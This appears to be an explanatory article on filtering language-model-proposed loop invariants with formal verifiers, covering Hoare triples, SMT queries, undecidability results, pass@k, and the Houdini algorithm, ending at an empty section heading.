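# Filtering program specifications written by language models with formal verifiers

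## What a loop invariant is and how a verifier checks it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a requirement on every possible input, whereas testing shows this only for the inputs tried. A specification is a logical statement of that requirement. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the code meets the specification and returns proved, refuted or unknown.

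Verifiers need more specifications than most programmers want to write. For a program with a loop, they usually need a loop invariant, a statement that is true when execution reaches the loop and after every pass through it. Finding a useful invariant takes thought, and since 2023 several research groups have used large language models to propose them. Many of the proposals are wrong, but a verifier can check them mechanically, so a wrong one need waste only computing time. The number of programs verified then depends a good deal on what happens to the proposals that fail.

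### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

A precondition states what must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition states what must hold when it finishes. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* joined the two in a single formula, now called the Hoare triple. Most authors today write it as {P} S {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

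A triple requires Q to hold only if S finishes. Computer scientists call this weaker guarantee partial correctness. A program that runs forever therefore satisfies every triple, which Hoare listed among the deficiencies of his rules. Termination needs a separate argument, usually through a loop variant, the term used in *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) for a quantity, such as a natural number, that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink forever.

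For code without loops, a triple can be proved by substitution. Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards from the result. If a statement about x must hold after x := x + 1, then the same statement with x + 1 in place of x must hold before. For example, "x > 0" holds afterwards exactly when "x + 1 > 0" held beforehand. Working from the last instruction to the first yields the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the postcondition. *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues, 2023) handles an if-statement by requiring the condition for its "then" part when the test is true and the condition for its "else" part when the test is false.

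### The rule for loops

Substitution breaks down at a loop, because the number of passes may depend on the input and nobody can say in advance how often to substitute. The way round this is to find one statement that survives any single pass. Take a loop "while B do S" with precondition P and target property Q, the assertion or postcondition that somebody has fixed in advance and wants proved. A statement I does the job if it meets three conditions:

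- Entry: P implies I.
- Preservation: if I and B both hold and S runs once, I holds again.
- Sufficiency: if I holds and B is false, so that the loop has ended, Q follows.

The names of these conditions vary. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) calls the entry, preservation and sufficiency conditions initiation, consecution and safety. A statement is inductive if it meets the entry and preservation conditions, and sufficient if it also meets the sufficiency condition.

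The entry check shows that I holds before the first pass. The preservation check shows that if I and B hold before a pass, I holds after it. By induction, I then holds after any number of passes, as Furia and colleagues explain. When the loop ends, I still holds and B is false. The verifier therefore needs only three finite checks to cover an unlimited number of executions.

### An example in full

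*Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rule with a loop that moves a number from one variable to another, one unit at a time. The variables are integers of unlimited size.

```
// precondition: n ≥ 0, x = n, y = 0
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - 1;
    y = y + 1;
}
// target property: y = n
```

The invariant is "x + y = n and x ≥ 0". On entry x equals n and y equals 0, so the sum is n, and x is not negative because n is not. Each pass lowers x by one and raises y by one, so their sum does not change. A pass starts only if x > 0, so x is at least 1 before the pass and at least 0 after it. When the loop ends, x > 0 is false. Together with x ≥ 0 this means x = 0, so x + y = n gives y = n, regardless of how many passes the loop made.

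The statement "y ≤ n" is true throughout the loop, because y increases from 0 to n and stops there, but it is not inductive. The preservation condition covers every state in which the candidate and the loop test hold, including states that the program never reaches. One of these is n = 5, x = 1, y = 5, where y ≤ n holds and the loop test allows another pass, which raises y to 6. The statement x + y = n excludes this state, and "y ≤ n" passes when the two are checked together. If x is positive and x + y = n, then y is less than n and can increase by one without exceeding it. Whether a true statement passes the check can therefore depend on which other statements are checked with it.

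The statement "x + y = n" alone has the opposite defect. It is inductive, since it holds on entry and each pass preserves the sum, but it is not sufficient. The loop ends when x is 0 or less, and the state n = 5, x = −1, y = 6 satisfies both the statement and the exit condition, but y does not equal n. The invariant also needs x ≥ 0.

Language models make this kind of mistake in practice. One program in the tests of Kamath and colleagues repeatedly increments y and z, increments x only when a total k is divisible by 3, and resets k to x + y + z. The goal is to prove that x, y and z are equal. GPT-4's answers contained the inductive set k = x + y + z, x ≤ y and y = z, which is too weak to prove that x = y. The proof would have succeeded with x = y in place of x ≤ y.

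### From conditions to solver queries

A verifier turns the three conditions into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as the widely used Z3. The solver searches for values of the variables that make a formula true, using built-in procedures for theories such as integer arithmetic.

Take the preservation condition of the example. The invariant must hold after the two assignments. Substituting backwards, first y + 1 for y and then x − 1 for x, turns "x + y = n and x ≥ 0" into "(x − 1) + (y + 1) = n and x − 1 ≥ 0". The verification condition is that this follows from the invariant and the loop test:

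x + y = n and x ≥ 0 and x > 0 implies (x − 1) + (y + 1) = n and x − 1 ≥ 0.

The formula must hold for all values, but a solver searches for individual values that satisfy a formula. The verifier therefore negates the formula and has the solver look for values that break it. These would satisfy x + y = n and x > 0, and also either (x − 1) + (y + 1) ≠ n or x − 1 < 0. The first alternative simplifies to x + y ≠ n, which contradicts x + y = n, and the second requires an integer greater than 0 and less than 1. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the condition. For the candidate "y ≤ n", the query is y ≤ n, x > 0 and y + 1 > n. The solver returns "satisfiable" and can supply a counterexample such as n = 5, x = 1, y = 5.

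*Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme with Z3 directly. One candidate it tested, sn = i − 1, passed the entry and preservation checks, but Z3 then found the state i = 0, size = −2, sn = −1, in which the loop has ended and the candidate holds but the required sn = 0 does not. The paper's printed listing places all three negated conditions before a single satisfiability command, although its text describes a separate result for each. A joint query like this only checks whether some values break all three conditions at once. For "x + y = n" alone, it would be unsatisfiable merely because the entry condition cannot fail, and the insufficient candidate would be accepted. A proof requires separate queries, or one query for values that break at least one condition.

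Other verifiers rewrite the program first. *Boogie*, by Barnett, Chang and colleagues, describes how the verifier of the same name handles a loop. It checks the invariant before the loop, then gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value and assumes that the invariant holds for those values. It analyzes the loop body once without executing it and checks the invariant again. After the loop, the verifier can use only the invariant and the exit condition to reason about the changed variables. A true statement can therefore fail to verify, because the verifier has discarded the information about how those variables got their values, and the invariant must include whatever the proof still needs.

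### Which verifiers find invariants themselves

Four tools recur in research on language models and invariants. They differ in how much they ask of whoever writes the specification.

- Frama-C analyses C programs. Its WP plug-in checks annotations, and Kamath and colleagues note that it does not attempt to construct inductive invariants.
- Boogie is an intermediate language, and also a tool, on which builders of verifiers for several programming languages rely. The tool infers some simple invariants, for instance that a loop counter is never negative, and needs the rest from outside.
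- OpenJML checks Java programs against annotations in the Java Modeling Language. In its tutorial the user writes the invariants, and OpenJML infers only the list of variables that a simple loop may change.
- Ultimate Automizer searches for the invariants itself and aims to return either a proof or a counterexample.

For Frama-C, the *WP Plug-in Manual* by Baudin, Bobot and colleagues (2026) lists two verification conditions for each loop invariant, "established" and "preserved", and one for each assertion. Checking whether an invariant is sufficient therefore means checking the target assertion.

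If a verifier builds its own invariants, a successful proof may depend little on the language model. The source of the invariant is clearer with Frama-C's WP plug-in. Automatic search can still be effective. Kamath and colleagues found that Ultimate Automizer proved 430 of 469 single-loop C programs within a limit of 300 seconds each. But it failed on a version of the x and y loop with unsigned integers, where x cannot be negative and the invariant "x + y = n", which GPT-4 supplied, is sufficient.

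### Why finding is harder than checking

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and target property, whether a suitable invariant exists. Shoham proved that the problem is undecidable even when the programs and invariants use only linear integer arithmetic (addition, comparison and multiplication by constants).

Her proof starts from a correct program that has no linear invariant strong enough to prove it correct. Given a positive input x, a first loop adds x to y1 x times, and a second loop adds x to y2 2x times. At the end y2 must equal 2·y1, which holds because y1 is x² and y2 is 2x². Proving this requires the fact that y1 = x² between the loops, and linear formulas cannot express a square. Any linear formula describes a finite number of convex regions, and a convex region that contains two points also contains their midpoint. There are infinitely many even inputs, so at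 least one region must contain the states for two of them. Suppose these are 2 and 4. Between the loops, y1 is then 4 in one state and 16 in the other, and the second loop has 4 or 8 passes left. The midpoint has x = 3, y1 = 10 and 6 passes left. From there the second loop ends with y2 = 18, while 2·y1 is 20. The formula therefore allows a state that leads to failure, so it cannot be both inductive and sufficient.

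Shoham then runs an arbitrary two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, in step with this program and stops both if the machine halts. If the machine halts, a finite list of linear cases describes everything that can happen, so a linear invariant exists. If it never halts, the midpoint argument shows that no linear invariant exists. A method that could always decide whether a linear invariant exists could therefore decide whether any such machine halts, which Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out.

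Deciding whether a suitable invariant exists can be easier if its shape is fixed in advance. For linear programs, the question is decidable when the invariant consists of a lower and an upper bound for each variable. For polyhedra, which can be defined by any finite number of linear inequalities, the question stayed open until September 2026. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proved that it is undecidable, even with six numerical variables.

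A remark by Monniaux explains why guessing makes sense. One can list all possible polyhedral invariants and check each with a solver, since each check is a decidable query in linear arithmetic. The search eventually reaches a suitable invariant if one exists and otherwise never ends. Undecidability therefore comes from the search, since checking a single candidate is decidable. A language model replaces the blind list with educated guesses, and the validity of the resulting proof does not depend on where the guess came from.

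### Why "unknown" is not "false"

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false statement as proved. A sound verifier may still be incomplete, meaning it cannot prove some true statements. Incompleteness has several causes.

Linear integer arithmetic is decidable, but integer arithmetic with multiplication of variables is not, so no solver can decide every such formula. Statements about all elements of an array or all objects in memory cause similar trouble. Barnett and colleagues reported that heavy use of such statements sometimes exhausted the resources of the prover they used at the time, and they warned that the prover's incompleteness could produce spurious error reports.

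A prover can also run out of time on a correct candidate. The default limit for a prover call in Frama-C's WP plug-in is 2 seconds. Kamath and colleagues allowed 3 seconds, and Bharti and colleagues allowed 5. A correct candidate can fail on a slow machine and pass on a fast one, so the plug-in also offers a limit in prover steps, which does not depend on the machine. Verifiers also make simplifications to keep their formulas manageable, and some true properties can't be proved as a result. Even a counterexample is not always conclusive. Baudin and colleagues caution that the values a prover returns reflect conditions that are necessary for a proof obligation to be wrong but may not be sufficient in practice.

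The full system built by Kamath and colleagues left 71 of 469 programs unproved. In 10 of these cases, the model had produced a correct set of invariants but Frama-C rejected it, probably because the solver reasoned imprecisely. Some of the 10 involved remainders after division, which the researchers thought modern solvers could easily handle. Counting rejections therefore overstates how often the model was wrong, since a rejected candidate may be false, true but not inductive, or both true and inductive but too hard for the tool to prove.

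A "proved" result also has limits. By default, the WP plug-in assumes that the program never commits a runtime error, such as reading through an invalid pointer, unless the user has it generate checks for these errors. One of its optional settings treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, which the manual calls "completely unsound". A specification can also be proved because it requires very little of the program.

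### Four ways to use a model's answer

A completion is one answer sampled from a model. It may contain several candidates, which are individual specifications that no verifier has checked yet.

If a tool uses a model's proposed invariant without checking it, the tool can accept an incorrect program. Suppose a model proposes "y = n" for the example loop and the tool assumes it without proof. The target property then follows immediately, and it would follow even if the loop body were wrong.

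Whole-answer checking submits each completion to the verifier as a unit. If every candidate invariant in it passes and the target property follows, the program is proved; otherwise the whole completion is discarded. With a sound verifier, this method accepts no invalid candidates, but it also discards many useful ones. For example, a completion with "x + y = n", "x ≥ 0" and "y < n" fails because "y < n" is false on entry when n is 0, even though the proof needs only the other two candidates.

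Filtering removes the bad candidates and keeps the rest, most often with the Houdini algorithm, which repeatedly deletes whatever the verifier cannot prove. It can also work on the pooled candidates of several completions. If one completion contains only "x + y = n" and another only "x ≥ 0" and "y ≤ n", neither is enough to prove the program by itself, but together they are. Pooling therefore provides the second gain, which is that more programs are proved from the same model outputs.

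Repair sends the verifier's findings back to the model, perhaps with a counterexample such as n = 0, x = 0, y = 0, and prompts it for a new attempt. Unlike filtering, repair can add a statement that no earlier completion contained, but it requires more model calls.

Kamath and colleagues compared the last three on their 469 programs, using GPT-4. With 15 completions per program, whole-answer checking proved 293 programs. Filtering the pooled candidates from the same completions proved 383, a gain of 90 with no further output from the model. Splitting the budget into 8 initial completions and up to 7 rounds of repair, with filtering still in place, raised the total to 398. Most of the improvement over whole-answer checking therefore came from filtering.

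## How language models propose invariants, and how often they are right

### What the prompt contains

A prompt for an invariant usually contains the program, the target property and the required syntax for the answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give the model a C program that ends in an assertion and request invariants "as valid C assertions that help prove the assertion". They also advise the model to consider the case where the loop never runs and the moment when it exits, and to repeat any precondition that is also an invariant. The model returns a short list of assertions, which the tool passes to Frama-C.

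Other researchers first translate the program into logic. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, used problems in which one formula describes the state before the loop, a second the effect of one pass and a third the goal. In some prompts they also told the model that the invariant must hold before the loop, in every pass and after the loop ends, and that it must not use undeclared variables or assume anything about variables without an initial value. Other prompts contained worked examples (few-shot prompting), in this case two similar problems, each with a correct invariant.

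### Why researchers sample several answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so repeating a prompt produces little or nothing new. At higher temperatures the answers differ, and one may contain an idea the others lack.

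The usual measure of success with several completions is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k completions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem they sample n completions, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

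where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k completions that contain no correct one. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model gives 10 completions for a program and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and 56 of them include only wrong completions. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

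Chen and colleagues showed that 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose a model generates two completions, each correct with probability one half, so that the true pass@2 is 75%. The sample contains no correct answers a quarter of the time, one correct answer half the time, and two a quarter of the time. The biased formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages to the true 75%.

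The best temperature depends on k, the number of samples. For one model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when k is large because only one of them has to be correct.

Li and colleagues found that a model that is right more often with one answer can solve slightly fewer programs when given five. They ran several models five times on each of 460 C programs and recorded whether the first answer in each run passed Frama-C. GPT-4.1's first answer passed in 55% of its 2,300 runs, compared with 30% for o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. But o4-mini solved 324 programs at least once in the five runs, while GPT-4.1 solved 305.

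Repeated sampling also helps much less than you would expect from the average success rate. If GPT-4.1 had a 55% chance on every program, five independent attempts would solve about 98% of them. It solved 66%, because it was nearly always right on some programs and nearly always wrong on others.

### Pass@k presupposes a checker

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any sampled completion is correct, but a user still has to find that completion. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the result of an oracle that picks the best completion. They tested selection methods on a version of their model Codex that writes Python functions, generating 100 completions per problem. Selecting a completion that passed the unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Selecting the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% solved with a single completion.

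A programmer who wants a new function often has no tests to show which completions are correct. For loop invariants, a verifier can check each candidate, in normal use as well as in experiments, which is a large part of why sampling suits the problem so well. Without a verifier, 50 completions with one correct invariant among them would be of little use, because it would be hard to tell which one was correct.

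With whole-answer checking, pass@k also gives no credit for the correct invariants in failed completions, which filtering could still use.

### Early scoring against Daikon

Early work judged models' invariants without a verifier. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023), Pei, Bieber and colleagues tested whether a model could predict invariants from source code alone. According to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025), Pei's team fine-tuned models on Java programs annotated with invariants from the tool Daikon. The best variant used a scratchpad, where the model wrote down invariants one after another as it worked through the program. Its invariants were comparable in quality to those of a dynamic analysis tool given records of five program runs.

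Daikon executes a program, records the values of its variables and reports properties that held every time. It chooses these properties from a fixed list of forms, such as one variable being less than another. Its reports are therefore guesses based on the runs it recorded. If the loop that moves x into y runs only with n = 5, "y ≤ 5" holds in every observation but fails when n is 6.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, object that Pei and colleagues judged a model's answer by comparing it directly with Daikon's. A model that answers "a ≥ 1" may lose credit because Daikon's output was "a > 0", although the two mean the same for integers, while one that reproduces a false invariant from Daikon gets credit for it. The comparison also doesn't test whether the invariant is strong enough to prove anything.

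Invariants that hold in a given set of program runs are often false in general. A manual check in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) found this problem in 76% of the sampled invariants from Daikon and 18% of those from Oca, a tool that tests a language model's candidates against program runs. The rate depends heavily on the runs. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between the size of the test suite and the validity of the invariants. But more tests do not help if they all follow the same pattern. *ClassInvGen* (2025) describes tests that always filled a vector in increasing order, so incorrect invariants passed even a second set of tests.

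Human judgement is not a safe replacement either. *Are My Invariants Valid?* summarises a user study in which participants misjudged between 26% and 59% of the incorrect invariants. The 76% figure also comes from manual inspection, which is a reason to treat it as approximate.

Pei and colleagues also had program understanding and bug finding in mind, and a likely invariant can be useful for these. It is not enough for a proof, and later studies mostly use a verifier to check whether a proposed invariant is correct.

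### How often the proposals are right

Akhond and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters, using the solver Z3 to check the invariants. They drew 210 problems at random from 429 for which earlier work had found a correct invariant. The full benchmark has 940 problems, so their success rates apply to the part known to be solvable.

The study began with three models. Llama 3.1 8B mostly described the problem in ordinary language and never followed the requested format, so it was dropped. Mistral-large gave syntactically correct invariants in 73% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in every case. The table shows the share of problems for which GPT-4o produced at least one correct invariant.

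| Prompt | 10 completions | 30 completions | 50 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 19% | 32% | 40% |
| Instructions | 27% | 41% | 49% |
| Two worked examples | 61% | 72% | 76% |
| Instructions and examples | 57% | 73% | 78% |

Worked examples made far more difference than instructions. Ten completions with examples solved more problems than fifty with instructions. Mistral-large followed the same pattern. At 50 completions, it solved 21% of problems without instructions, 31% with instructions and 73% with examples.

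Part of the rise from 40% to 76% may come from near-duplicates in the benchmark, so the gain is likely to be smaller on unfamiliar loops. Akhond and colleagues chose the examples from the same benchmark by comparing the structure of the formulas, and the example and problem they print to illustrate the method are almost identical. In both, x starts at 1 and y at 0, and while y is below 1,024, each pass sets x to 0 and adds 1 to y. The only difference is the goal, which is x = 0 at the end in the example and x ≠ 1 in the problem. Any invariant that proves the first goal also proves the second, so the model could copy the answer.

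The best figure, 78%, came from prompts with both instructions and examples, but the researchers excluded the 53% of these prompts that failed because they exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens. The remaining prompts were shorter and probably belonged to simpler problems, so a lead of two percentage points is no evidence that instructions add anything to good examples.

When the prompt showed a wrong invariant and explained why it failed, GPT-4o solved 34% of the problems, fewer than with no examples. An invariant can be wrong in endless ways, so ruling out one of them gives the model little information about the right answer.

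Splitting the task did not help either. The researchers asked the model for separate formulas for the entry, preservation and sufficiency conditions, then had it combine them. GPT-4o's success rates on the separate conditions were 45%, 15% and 40%, but the combined answers solved at most 8% of the problems. GPT-4o solved only 15 of the 26 problems for which it had met every condition separately.

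One reason to expect this is that a single formula has to meet all three conditions at once, and formulas that meet them separately may not contain the parts needed to build it. In the loop that moves x into y, for example, "true" meets the entry and preservation conditions, and "y = n" meets the sufficiency condition. Joining them with "and" gives "y = n", which is false on entry unless n is 0. Joining them with "or" gives "true", which doesn't meet the sufficiency condition.

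These models date from 2024, and Wei and colleagues found that newer and larger ones generally do better.

### What goes wrong

The simplest failures never reach the solver. A proposed invariant may have unbalanced parentheses, use an undeclared variable, or contain an expression such as "a += 1", which changes the program's state instead of describing it. Such errors remain common in harder specification languages. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which covers a verifier whose specifications must also describe memory, reports that 23% of the 1,652 errors in 354 failing functions were syntax or type errors.

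A candidate can also be false on entry, often because of an unusual input. One problem used by Akhond and colleagues starts i, j and k at 0 and leaves n unrestricted, and an answer to it failed for n = −1. A candidate such as "i ≤ n" looks natural for a counting loop but would fail the same way, because it is true on entry only if n is not negative.

Preservation failures are harder to spot because the candidate may still be true, like "y ≤ n" in the loop that moves x into y. Li and colleagues describe a program in which k stays 0 if a variable called flag is set, and j always equals 2k + 2 otherwise. The model proposed that k = 0 or j = 2k + 2, which is correct. But this candidate doesn't connect the two cases to flag, so the preservation check can start with j = 2k + 2 and then take the branch meant for the other case, which breaks the equation. The invariant has to state which case belongs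 to which value of flag.

Other candidates pass both checks but are too weak to prove the goal. In another program from Li and colleagues, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass raises or lowers a by 1. The goal is to show that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1 and that j is at least 1, but it left out the upper bound j ≤ m + 1. Without that bound, the state m = 1, j = 5, a = 4 satisfies the invariants and the exit condition, even though a is greater than m.

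When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the useful bound on a with the goal itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. Restating the goal always meets the sufficiency condition, so the new invariant works only if the loop preserves it. This loop does not, because a pass that starts with a = m can raise a to m + 1.

A model's success rate depends on whether one counts valid invariants or completed proofs, because a valid invariant can be too weak to complete a proof. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports on a study in which GPT-3.5 had up to five attempts at each of 106 C programs. It produced valid invariants for 75 programs, but these enabled Frama-C to verify only 22.

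### Can the model correct its own mistakes?

Akhond and colleagues also tested whether models could repair wrong invariants. They took the first two wrong invariants for each of the 210 problems, 420 in all, and returned them to the model with the condition that had failed. GPT-4o repaired 6% and Mistral-large 4%. In some of these repairs, the model only removed a stray word, such as "code", that had made the formula unreadable. When the prompt also contained the variable values that broke the condition, the rates rose to 16% and 7%.

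The 16% is a share of individual wrong invariants, whereas the 78% for generation is a share of problems with up to 50 completions each, so the gap between them exaggerates how much harder repair is. Still, repair went badly in the case the researchers examined most closely. One invariant failed for n = −1. The model changed it to cover that value, but the new version failed for n = −2. The next version covered −2 but failed on another case. After several rounds, the model produced the first invariant again and repeated the same repairs.

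## Removing bad candidates with the Houdini algorithm

The Houdini algorithm uses the verifier to delete bad candidates from the set the model has already written. It needs no further output from the model, whereas repair works only if the model can identify what was wrong with its answer.

Flanagan and Leino designed the Houdini algorithm (*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, 2000) for ESC/Java, a checker that looks for common errors in Java programs, such as the use of a null pointer. ESC/Java relied on annotations, which programmers were reluctant to write. An earlier tool by the same researchers added annotations one by one, following the checker's suggestions, but some suggestions were wrong and led to further errors. Houdini instead starts with far too many annotations and removes those that the checker refutes.

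Flanagan and Leino generated the candidates from templates. For example, they compared each integer field with other fields and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1, using all six comparison operators. For a program of 36,000 lines, the templates produced 25,703 candidates, of which 31% survived. Some survivors were useless, such as the statement that an array's length is at least −1. ESC/Java also misses some errors by design, so a false candidate could survive.

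Later researchers wrote more specialised templates. Betts, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation*, developed 19 rules for programs that run on graphics processors, and the resulting candidates helped verify 231 of the 253 programs that needed invariants. A language model can replace such rules and propose candidates that they would not generate, while the deletion step stays the same.

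### The algorithm step by step

For a program with one loop, Houdini works as follows:

1. Collect all the candidates in one pool and add them to the program as loop invariants.
2. Run the verifier, which checks whether each candidate holds on entry and whether one pass preserves it. For the preservation check, the verifier assumes that every candidate in the pool was true when the pass began.
3. Delete the candidates that fail either check.
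4. If step 3 deleted anything, return to step 2 with the smaller pool. Otherwise stop.

The remaining candidates are inductive together, and the verifier can use them to try to prove the target property. The algorithm has to repeat the check because each deletion removes an assumption that other candidates may have needed to pass.

The loop that moves x into y, one unit per pass, shows how this happens. It starts with x = n and y = 0, and the target property is y = n. Suppose the pool contains five candidates:

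| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = n | passes | passes | passes |
| x ≥ 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| y ≤ n | passes | passes | passes |
| x = n | fails | deleted | deleted |
| y ≤ 1 | passes | fails | deleted |

In round 1, all five candidates hold on entry. For the preservation check, the verifier assumes all five and the loop test x > 0. The assumptions x + y = n and x = n together imply y = 0, so after one iteration x is n − 1 and y is 1, and the candidate x = n fails. The candidate y ≤ 1 passes, but only because the assumption x = n makes y equal 0 before the iteration.

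In round 2, the verifier can no longer assume x = n. The state n = 2, x = 1, y = 1 satisfies the four remaining candidates and the loop test, but the next iteration raises y to 2, so Houdini deletes y ≤ 1. The candidate y ≤ n still passes because the verifier can still assume x + y = n.

In round 3, all three remaining candidates pass and the verifier proves the goal. The proof does not need the candidate y ≤ n because it follows from the other two, but keeping it does no harm. If all five candidates had come from one completion, whole-answer checking would have rejected them all, including the two that complete the proof.

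A pool may also contain candidates that contradict each other. While they remain, no state satisfies all the assumptions of the preservation check, so every candidate passes it. The entry check still removes at least one of them, because the initial state cannot satisfy them all. Betts and colleagues trace an example in which seven candidates include a contradictory pair. The first round deletes only candidates that are false on entry, and the preservation check starts to reject candidates in the second round.

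This works only if the verifier checks every candidate. Flanagan and Leino pointed out that it could not do so for library methods whose code was unavailable for analysis. If Houdini generated one guess that a method's result is negative and another that it is not, ESC/Java could not refute either. It would then treat the method as never returning and would not check the code after the call. The researchers therefore used only library guesses that did not contradict one another.

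### Why it finds the largest inductive subset

Houdini returns the largest inductive subset of the pool if the verifier decides every condition correctly. Flanagan and Leino leave the proof to a companion paper, but the argument is short.

Houdini keeps every statement in any inductive subset of the pool. For example, x + y = n and x ≥ 0 form such a subset. Both hold on entry, so neither fails the entry check. Both also hold after any loop iteration that starts with both true. Houdini's preservation check assumes other statements as well, but these can only exclude starting states, so they can't make either statement fail. Both therefore survive the first round, and the same reasoning applies to each later round.

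Houdini thus never deletes a member of any inductive subset. The final pool is inductive, because no candidate in it fails, and it contains every other inductive subset. Only one set can meet both conditions, so the order of the candidates does not affect the result.

Houdini succeeds whenever some inductive subset of the candidates is sufficient for the proof, because the final pool contains that subset and extra true statements do not invalidate the proof. Houdini does not need to try each subset separately, even though the number of subsets grows from 32 for five candidates to more than 10^18 for 60.

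Houdini needs few rounds because every round except the last deletes at least one candidate. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) gives a limit of n + 1 rounds for n candidates. The version used by Kamath and colleagues needs at most n, because it reports failure as soon as the pool is empty. The tool described in *AutoVerus* (2024), which generates proofs for Rust programs, relies on the same linear limit when it deletes unprovable annotations from a model's answer.

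A round is one run of the verifier on the whole program, which can require many solver queries. Frama-C checks two conditions for each candidate, so the example's three rounds check 10, 8 and 6 conditions, plus those for the target property.

The guarantee also depends on which candidates the verifier reports as failures. Kamath and colleagues require it to report a preservation failure only if the candidate fails with the entire pool assumed, including candidates that have themselves failed. A verifier that checked each candidate alone would delete y ≤ n in the first round, even though x + y = n helps prove it. This mistake can't make Houdini accept an invalid set, because the final pool still has to pass, but it can prevent Houdini from finding a valid one.

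### When the verifier answers "unknown"

Real verifiers cannot always decide whether a condition holds. Houdini deletes any candidate that the verifier fails to prove, whether the candidate is false or the solver could not reach an answer.

In the example, suppose that the solver times out in round 1 while checking whether a pass preserves x + y = n. Houdini deletes this candidate together with x = n. In round 2, y ≤ n can no longer be proved without x + y = n. The state n = 1, x = 1, y = 1 satisfies all the remaining candidates, but the next pass raises y to 2, which violates both y ≤ n and y ≤ 1. Only x ≥ 0 remains, which is inductive but does not constrain y. The single timeout has prevented the proof, even though the model supplied every statement that the proof needed.

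Whether the solver can prove a statement can depend on how the model writes it. Neider and colleagues describe a program that builds the inverse B of an array A. One candidate states that A[B[x]] = x for every x in range. Another adds the condition inImage(x), where inImage is a function that always returns true. The two candidates mean the same, but the solver can prove only the longer one. The solver uses a statement about all values by substituting particular values, and it uses the term inImage(x) to find the right ones. The program can be verified with the longer candidate once the shorter one is dropped.

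Neider and colleagues knew of no general argument for why Houdini should work with a verifier that cannot decide everything, so they supplied one. Their argument assumes that if the verifier cannot prove a result from certain assumptions, it also cannot prove the same result from weaker assumptions, or a stronger result from the same ones. Under this condition, Houdini finds a set of candidates that the verifier can prove, if the pool contains one.

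A time limit can break this rule. A large pool gives the solver more formulas to work through, so it may run out of time on a candidate that it could prove in a smaller pool. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether its 3-second limit was too short. Raising the limit to 5 and then 10 seconds did not change how many of the small test programs Frama-C verified.

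### Why filtering proves more programs

Checking a completion as a whole can discard many correct candidates. For example, suppose a completion contains five candidates, each independently correct with probability 0.85. All five are correct with probability 0.85^5, or about 44%, so more than half of the completions fail even though 85% of the candidates are correct.

If the proof needs only two of the five candidates, filtering succeeds 72% of the time, because only those two have to be right.

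Pooling several completions helps even if the proof needs all five statements. With three completions, the chance that at least one is entirely right is 83%. With pooling, each statement only has to be right in at least one completion. A given statement is wrong in all three with probability 0.15^3, or about 0.3%, so the pool contains all five right statements 98% of the time.

These numbers are too optimistic because they assume independence. A model often repeats the same mistake, and a statement it never proposes will be missing from any pool. Longer answers are also risky under whole-answer checking because, by the same calculation, only 20% of completions would be entirely right with ten candidates instead of five. Under filtering, an additional wrong candidate mainly makes the verifier run longer.

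Kamath and colleagues give a real example of statements spread over several completions. A program starts with x = 0 and a positive n. Whenever a variable called input is not 0, the loop adds 1 to x, and it ends if x has reached n. The goal is to show that x = n at the end. Most of GPT-4's completions contained 0 ≤ x and x ≤ n. Some also included x < n for the case where input is 0, and others included it for the case where input is not 0.

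No completion contained both of these last statements. Together they mean that x is less than n at the start of every pass. Adding 1 therefore leaves x at most n, which proves the goal.

### What Loopy gained from it

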